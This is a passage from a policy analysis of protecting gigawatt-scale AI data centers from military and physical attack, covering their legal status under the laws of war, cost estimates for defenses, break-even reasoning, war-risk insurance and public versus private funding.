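Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified that treaty, but the American military uses much the same test.

A data center that serves shops and hospitals is a civilian object, even if its owner has military contracts elsewhere. The law applies to each building separately, so Iran could not make all of a company's property a lawful target by putting the company on a list.

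Serving military customers can make a data center a lawful target. A data center that helps an army choose targets probably makes an effective contribution to military action, but the advantage of destroying it is less certain if the army can move the work to another site within minutes. A campus might also qualify as a military objective by its purpose if the military plainly intends to use it later, though a vague possibility that its models could be useful would not be enough.

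The attacker also has to check the target beforehand and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy. If that was really the purpose, Iran attacked before making the required check. Lawyers disagree about whether civilian harm includes lost data and interrupted services or only deaths, injuries and physical damage.

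The United States defines military targets more broadly than most of its allies do. It includes objects that help an enemy sustain a war economically, and in 2015 it bombed oil trucks that earned money for the Islamic State. An enemy could use the same reasoning to argue for striking a commercial data center that supports a large part of the American economy.

### On a base, or next to one

Leasing land from the military doesn't by itself make a tenant's building a lawful target. "Location" in the legal test refers to places that matter militarily, such as a bridge on a supply route, and an attacker should normally judge a separate commercial building by its own use. The building could still be hit by weapons aimed at the rest of the base.

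| Data center | Likely legal status in a war | Danger from its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial, away from any base | Civilian | Low |
| Commercial, on a base | Normally still civilian | Missed shots, fires, loss of shared power |
| Military work, away from any base | Possibly a lawful target | Low |
| Military work, on a base | Probably a lawful target | Missed shots, fires, loss of shared power |

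Fort Bliss, with its commercial campus and Army section, could combine the second and fourth cases. If the campus and the Army section are in separate buildings with separate power and cooling, an attacker has a duty to distinguish between them where feasible. If they share a hall or a substation, the shared part may become a lawful target, and a strike on it would cut service to the commercial tenant as well as the Army. Defenders also have a duty to keep military targets away from crowded areas where feasible, which makes a site beside El Paso's homes harder to justify legally than one deep inside the base.

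Legal protection can't stop a missile aimed at a nearby target from going astray, so another attack on Al Dhafra Air Base could damage Stargate UAE. In the United States, the danger depends on what each base does. An enemy would want to destroy the missile defense radar at Clear, in Alaska, early in a major war, while Dugway is a less urgent target. Among the Energy Department's sites, Savannah River is a more likely target than Paducah because it still handles tritium for nuclear weapons.

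A tenant can reduce the danger by building far from the radar, runway or weapons store, and by not relying on the base's power. Being on a base may still help against spies and small drones, which are the more likely threats in peacetime. A company choosing between Clear and Dugway should consider what an enemy would target at each site even without the data center.

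## What protection costs and who pays

An owner could pay for guards, reinforced roofs, spare transformers and anti-drone guns with a few percent of the price of a gigawatt campus. Tunnels and SL5-type computer security could each cost more than all of these combined. Whether any of this protection is worth buying depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows, and on how much of the loss the buyer would bear.

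### The price of a gigawatt

The 1 GW first phase of Stargate UAE is a $30 billion project, according to Reuters. In the United States, a gigawatt campus would cost about $38 billion at Epoch AI's prices. The research firm Bernstein estimates $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). The Department of Energy's figure for Paducah is more than $100 billion for about 1.2 GW of computing, but that appears to include the power plant and batteries.

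Owning and running a gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, mostly because the chips lose value fast. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

Few prices for protecting such a site are public, so every figure in the table is an estimate and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The last column is the running cost plus 13% of the purchase price. Epoch AI uses that 13% rate to convert the price of a data center building into a yearly cost.

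| Measure | Purchase (estimate) | Running cost per year (estimate) | Total per year (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fences and guards | $20–60 million | $15–100 million | $20–110 million |
| Drone detection | $5–20 million | $1–5 million | $2–8 million |
| Guns, jammers and interceptor drones | $100–300 million | $20–60 million | $30–100 million |
| Reinforced construction | $300–900 million | Little | $40–120 million |
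| Spare equipment | $50–300 million | $2–10 million | $9–50 million |
| One Patriot battery with missiles | $1–2.5 billion | $50–100 million | $180–430 million |
| Underground construction, without delays | $1.2–3.7 billion | $10–50 million | $170–530 million |
| SL5-type security | $1–3 billion | $100–300 million | $230–690 million |

The main assumptions are:

- **Guards.** One post takes about five people to staff day and night, so 20 posts need 100 guards. At $150,000 each, including training and equipment, they cost $15 million a year. The upper figure is closer to nuclear weapons sites. NNSA has recently spent nearly $1 billion a year on security at eight main sites.
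- **Guns.** In 2022 the German manufacturer Rheinmetall sold two of its Skynex anti-aircraft gun systems for about €182 million.
- **Reinforced construction.** At Abilene's ratio of floor space to power, a gigawatt needs about 310,000 square meters. The table assumes $1,000 to $3,000 extra for each.
- **Underground construction.** The range runs from the price per cubic meter of Singapore's oil caverns to three times that.
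- **Spare equipment.** The owner buys a few large transformers at around $13 million each, plus switchgear and chillers.
- **SL5-type security.** Nobody has built it, so this is the weakest estimate. It assumes $3,000 to $10,000 extra per square meter for protected rooms and shielding, and 250 to 750 specialists at $400,000 a year.

The measures in the first five rows make a reasonable basic package. Together they cost about $0.5 billion to $1.6 billion to buy, or 1% to 4% of the campus's $38 billion price, plus roughly $100 million to $400 million a year. Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, says many data centers spend 5% or less of their construction budget on physical protection, and the largest companies sometimes spend less than 1%. The association represents firms that sell security equipment. At 1%, this campus would have $380 million for physical protection,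 which is less than the lowest estimate for buying the package.

### When protection pays

Suppose protection costs C a year, a successful attack loses L, and protection lowers an attack's chance of success by r. If the chance of an attack in any year is q, protection saves an average of q × r × L a year. It pays when:

q > C/(rL)

If protection costs $300 million a year, a successful attack would cause $12 billion in losses, and protection lowers an attack's chance of success by 80 percentage points (for example, from 90% to 10%), then protection pays when the chance of an attack is above about 3% a year, or one attack every 32 years.

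The $12 billion is roughly six months of revenue for a gigawatt campus. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a new 100-megawatt site takes in nearly $200 million a month, so a site ten times as large might take in $2 billion a month. The $12 billion excludes repairs, which would raise the loss, and savings on electricity, which would lower it.

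The formula should count only attacks that the protection could stop. Guns, for example, have an r of zero against hacking. Each measure also has to be worth its own cost. If nets and walls have already cut an attack's chance of success from 90% to 30%, adding guns that cut it to 10% has an r of only 0.2. At $65 million a year, the guns break even only if the chance of attack is at least 2.7%, even though they cost less than a quarter as much as the whole package.

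Spare equipment shortens the outage after an attack, though it doesn't stop the attack itself. If spending $30 million a year on spares cuts the outage from six months to one, it saves $10 billion after a successful attack. The spares are then worth their cost if the chance of such an attack is more than 0.3% a year. They also help after a storm or an ordinary breakdown, so an owner should usually buy them before buying guns.

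SL5-type security is harder for a company to justify. If losing a model would cost its owner $1 billion, the cheapest version in the table pays for itself only if a serious theft attempt is likely every three or four years. That rate is plausible, because cyberattacks are far more common than bombings. But much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country rather than the company.

### Putting a price on a national lead

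A government might count more than the owner's losses. Suppose an attack also costs the United States six months of its lead in AI. L is then $12 billion plus six times the value of a month's lead. With C and r as before:

| Assumed value of one month's lead | L | Break-even chance per year | One attack in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12 billion | 3.1% | 32 years |
| $1 billion | $18 billion | 2.1% | 48 years |
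| $10 billion | $72 billion | 0.5% | 190 years |
| $100 billion | $612 billion | 0.06% | 1,600 years |

The break-even chance doubles if protection costs twice as much or is half as effective, but it varies by a factor of 50 depending on the assumed value of the lead. Better estimates of what guns cost or how often they hit would therefore hardly change the answer.

Nobody can measure that value. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a lead of a year or more could decide a war would choose the bottom row or go further. A skeptic could reply that rivals copy new methods quickly, or that losing one campus would delay one company but not its American competitors. Someone who thinks the race is dangerous might welcome a delay.

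The argument is also open to abuse, because a high enough estimate of the lead's value would justify any expense. An agency could start with the measures that would be worth their cost even if the lead had no value, and openly treat the rest as a political choice.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that delay costs a data center more than any other outside factor they considered. Their 100-megawatt site is worth about $10 billion over its life, and opening a year late removes $543 million of that. Doubling the price of electricity would remove $441 million. They call their conclusions tentative, and multiplying the figures by ten for a gigawatt campus makes them rougher still:

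| Delay | Estimated loss for 1 GW |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.8 billion |
| 6 months | $3.5 billion |
| 1 year | $5.4 billion |
| 18 months | $8.8 billion |

Finishing a campus late delays its revenue, which makes that revenue worth less, and a company that trains models also falls behind its competitors. Builders usually install the chips last, so a construction delay doesn't necessarily leave chips idle. If the owner has already bought them, the loss is larger because they lose value even in a warehouse. About $26 billion of servers and network equipment with a five-year life loses around $5 billion of value in a year.

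A one-year delay for tunneling would therefore cost more than the highest estimate for the digging. Spread over the life of the building at 13%, the cost of the delay adds about $700 million a year and brings the yearly cost of going underground to between $0.9 billion and $1.2 billion. Even if burial saved all the chips in 90% of attacks, it would be worth the money only if the annual chance of an attack that would otherwise destroy every chip on the site were at least 4% to 5%. Such an attack is much less likely than a drone hitting a chiller.

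A year may also be optimistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the average American project takes 24 months from approval to running chips, while the Singapore caverns took about seven years. The UAE's reported plan avoids most of this delay by continuing to build the first phase on the surface and considering tunnels only for later sites.

Reinforcement can also be expensive if it delays construction. A month's delay costs about $600 million, as much as a mid-priced set of stronger roofs and walls. An owner who includes them in the first design might lose no time, but one who redesigns the campus halfway through could easily lose a month, which would double the cost of the reinforcement.

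### Spare capacity, backups or a second site

At Epoch AI's prices, $300 million a year would pay for about 35 megawatts of spare computing kept ready at another site, or 3.5% of the campus's capacity. That could serve the most important government users after an attack but could not continue a large training run. An idle duplicate of the whole campus would cost $8.5 billion a year, 28 times as much as the protection.

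Few companies would leave it idle. It is more realistic to split the same gigawatt between two 500-megawatt sites. Suppose the second substation, extra staff and long-distance fiber add $300 million a year. One strike would then cost $6 billion instead of $12 billion, so the split pays for itself if the chance of a successful strike is above 5% a year. That break-even point is somewhat worse than the basic package's 3%, but a second site also helps against missiles, earthquakes and regional blackouts, which guns and nets do not. But a determined enemy can hit both sites, as happened to Yandex, and a second site may give thieves another place to steal the model from.

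**Backups** cost so little that buying them leaves nearly all of the budget for other protections. Storing a hundred 20-terabyte checkpoints would cost about half a million dollars a year at $20 per terabyte per month. Backups were enough for most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf, but a training run also needs chips to resume on.

For some computing work, moving farther from the threat can replace hardening. Antoniuk reports that in 2023 Russian companies were already considering moving data from the Moscow area to sites east of the Urals. An AI campus would also need a gigawatt of power at the remote site.

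### What war insurance costs

Ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so owners have to buy separate war cover. *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) quotes prices from Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon. Before the war with Iran, $100 million of cover against war and terrorism in the Gulf cost $250,000 a year. By April 2026 it cost $5 million. The most cover a data center developer could buy for one property had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million, which is a third of 1% of the $30 billion price of Stargate UAE's first phase. If insurers were willing to cover the full $30 billion at the April rate, it would cost $1.5 billion a year.

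These prices roughly indicate how likely insurers think an attack is. They must cover expected losses, expenses and profit, so a price of 0.25% suggests that insurers expected to lose less than 0.25% of the insured value each year. If a campus faced a 0.25% yearly chance of attack, the $300 million package would save an average of only $24 million a year. At a 5% chance, it would save $480 million. On these figures, the package was not worth buying in the Gulf before the war but was afterward, though the April price probably also reflects a shortage of willing insurers.

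A data center campus in Indiana should be safer than one in the Gulf was before the war. Its owner could justify some guards and spare transformers on commercial grounds, but probably not the full set of protections.

The market was still under strain in July. Howden Re's *Navigating a market in motion* reports that many reinsurers, which insure insurers, were declining Gulf risks linked to Western interests. It puts worldwide premiums for political violence and terrorism cover at about $1.5 billion a year, while insured losses from the conflict could exceed $3 billion. Such losses would be a record for this kind of insurance, according to Browne Jacobson's *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*. New insurers were entering the market, so prices may ease.

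Even in peacetime, the largest data center campuses may be too valuable to insure fully. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* that up to half their value may be uninsured. Owners bear that part of the risk themselves, which gives them a reason to spend more on protection.

### Tenants, taxpayers and customers

The U.S. Army says companies will finance, build and run the data centers at Fort Bliss and Dugway "at no upfront cost to taxpayers." That promise covers only upfront costs. Army engineers negotiate the leases and help with the environmental reviews, and the Army will take its rent in computing power, which it wants for weapons systems and decision-making, according to The Washington Times (2026). Accepting computing power as rent still has a cost to taxpayers, because the Army gives up cash to get it.

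A tenant could also pay rent by providing protection, because the leasing law lists protection of military property among the services that can count as rent. If a tenant bought a $20 million counter-drone system for the base and the Army credited the cost against rent, taxpayers would give up $20 million of other rent, though that might be a good bargain.

Rent is too small to pay for much protection. Even at $250,000 an acre, a high price for desert, the 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss would be worth about $350 million. Annual rent at 8% of that value would bring in $28 million, less than a tenth of the $300 million package. The tenant or Congress would have to pay the rest.

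Customers could cover the cost of protection more easily. A gigawatt campus that earned $24 billion a year would have to raise its prices by little more than 1%. One company might hesitate to raise prices while its competitors spent nothing on protection, but a rule for the whole industry would remove that worry.

In an August 2026 decree, Russia threatened operators of poorly protected sites with a temporary state takeover. The decree covers energy, telecommunications, transportation and utilities, and the new rules also affect data centers that serve government agencies and banks. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the hosting company RUVDS, expects investment costs to rise significantly and customers to eventually pay higher prices, Antoniuk reports.

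The threat of a government takeover probably makes owners take security more seriously, but it doesn't give a company the ability to stop a missile. A government that takes over a poorly protected site still has to find the money and equipment to defend it. In the US, the Constitution would also require the government to pay fair compensation for the property it took. On federal land, a security clause in the lease is a milder option.

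### Should the public pay?

The best argument for public money is that the country may stand to lose more from an attack than the company does. A company that would lose $12 billion should buy the $300 million package only if the yearly chance of attack is above 3.1%. If a month of national lead is worth $10 billion, the country would want the package at any chance above 0.5%. Between those figures, the company could sensibly refuse to pay for protection that would be worth its price to the country.

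Supporters can also point out that defense against foreign governments is normally a public job, even at privately owned nuclear plants.

Public help with insurance also has precedents. Recamara (2026), in *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles*, describes a $40 billion US reinsurance facility, backed by Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway, that was set up as the cost of insuring ships in the Strait of Hormuz rose sharply. Since 2002 the federal government has also shared insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. Most of that program's coverage excludes wars declared by Congress, so it would help more after a bombing by extremists than after a missile strike.

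Opponents reply that the industry can afford its own protection. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who advise governments not to spend scarce public funds on such a lucrative business. Their advice is about attracting data centers, but the point about ability to pay also applies to defending them.

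The public already helps pay for data centers through state tax incentives. In the same model, these are typically worth $338 million to a 100-megawatt site, or about $3.4 billion to a gigawatt campus. That is more than twice the highest purchase price of the basic package, so a state could reasonably ask for better security in return.

A subsidy can also encourage bad choices, because an owner who expects the government to pay for air defense or cover losses has less reason to choose a safer site or split the computing between two sites. The companies that would receive the money also have an incentive to exaggerate the value of a national lead in AI.

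The case for public money is weakest for backups, spare transformers and sensible gaps between buildings, because a careful owner would want them anyway. It is strongest for drone defenses, which private companies are not allowed to operate, but the government could run these and charge the companies that benefit. Airline passengers already pay $5.60 per one-way trip toward airport security.
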